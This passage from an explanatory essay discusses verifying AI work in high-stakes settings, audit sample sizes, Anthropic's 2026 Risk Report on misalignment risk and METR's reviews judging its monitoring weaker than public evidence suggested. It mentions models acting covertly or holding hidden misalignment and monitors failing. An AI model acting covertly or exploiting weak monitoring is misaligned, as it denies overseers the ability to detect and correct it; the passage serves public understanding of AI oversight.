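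How much checking is enough also depends on who a mistake would harm. Osmani contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The developer can let an agent's mistake through and fix it the next day, but a mistake in the team's application might destroy customers' data.

### Relying on AI checks when the stakes are high

Random audits provide little assurance against rare disasters. To be 95% confident that fewer than one accepted item in 10,000 is dangerously faulty, auditors would have to check about 30,000 items and find no such fault, and they would have to be able to recognise one. For most high-stakes work, people therefore need other reasons to rely on an AI verifier, such as a formal proof, a way to undo mistakes before they do harm, or strict limits on what a failure can affect.

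AI companies already face this problem with their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is unlikely. It reasons that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly or to have severe hidden misalignment, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. These safeguards include automated monitoring of how staff use the models. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

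Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

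METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's account. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

People can reasonably rely on imperfect checks when a model is incapable of catastrophic harm, because it can't cause such harm even if a monitor fails. But that reason weakens as models become more capable, even if the monitoring stays just as good. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after the reviewers had received much more access to internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also found it plausible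 that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
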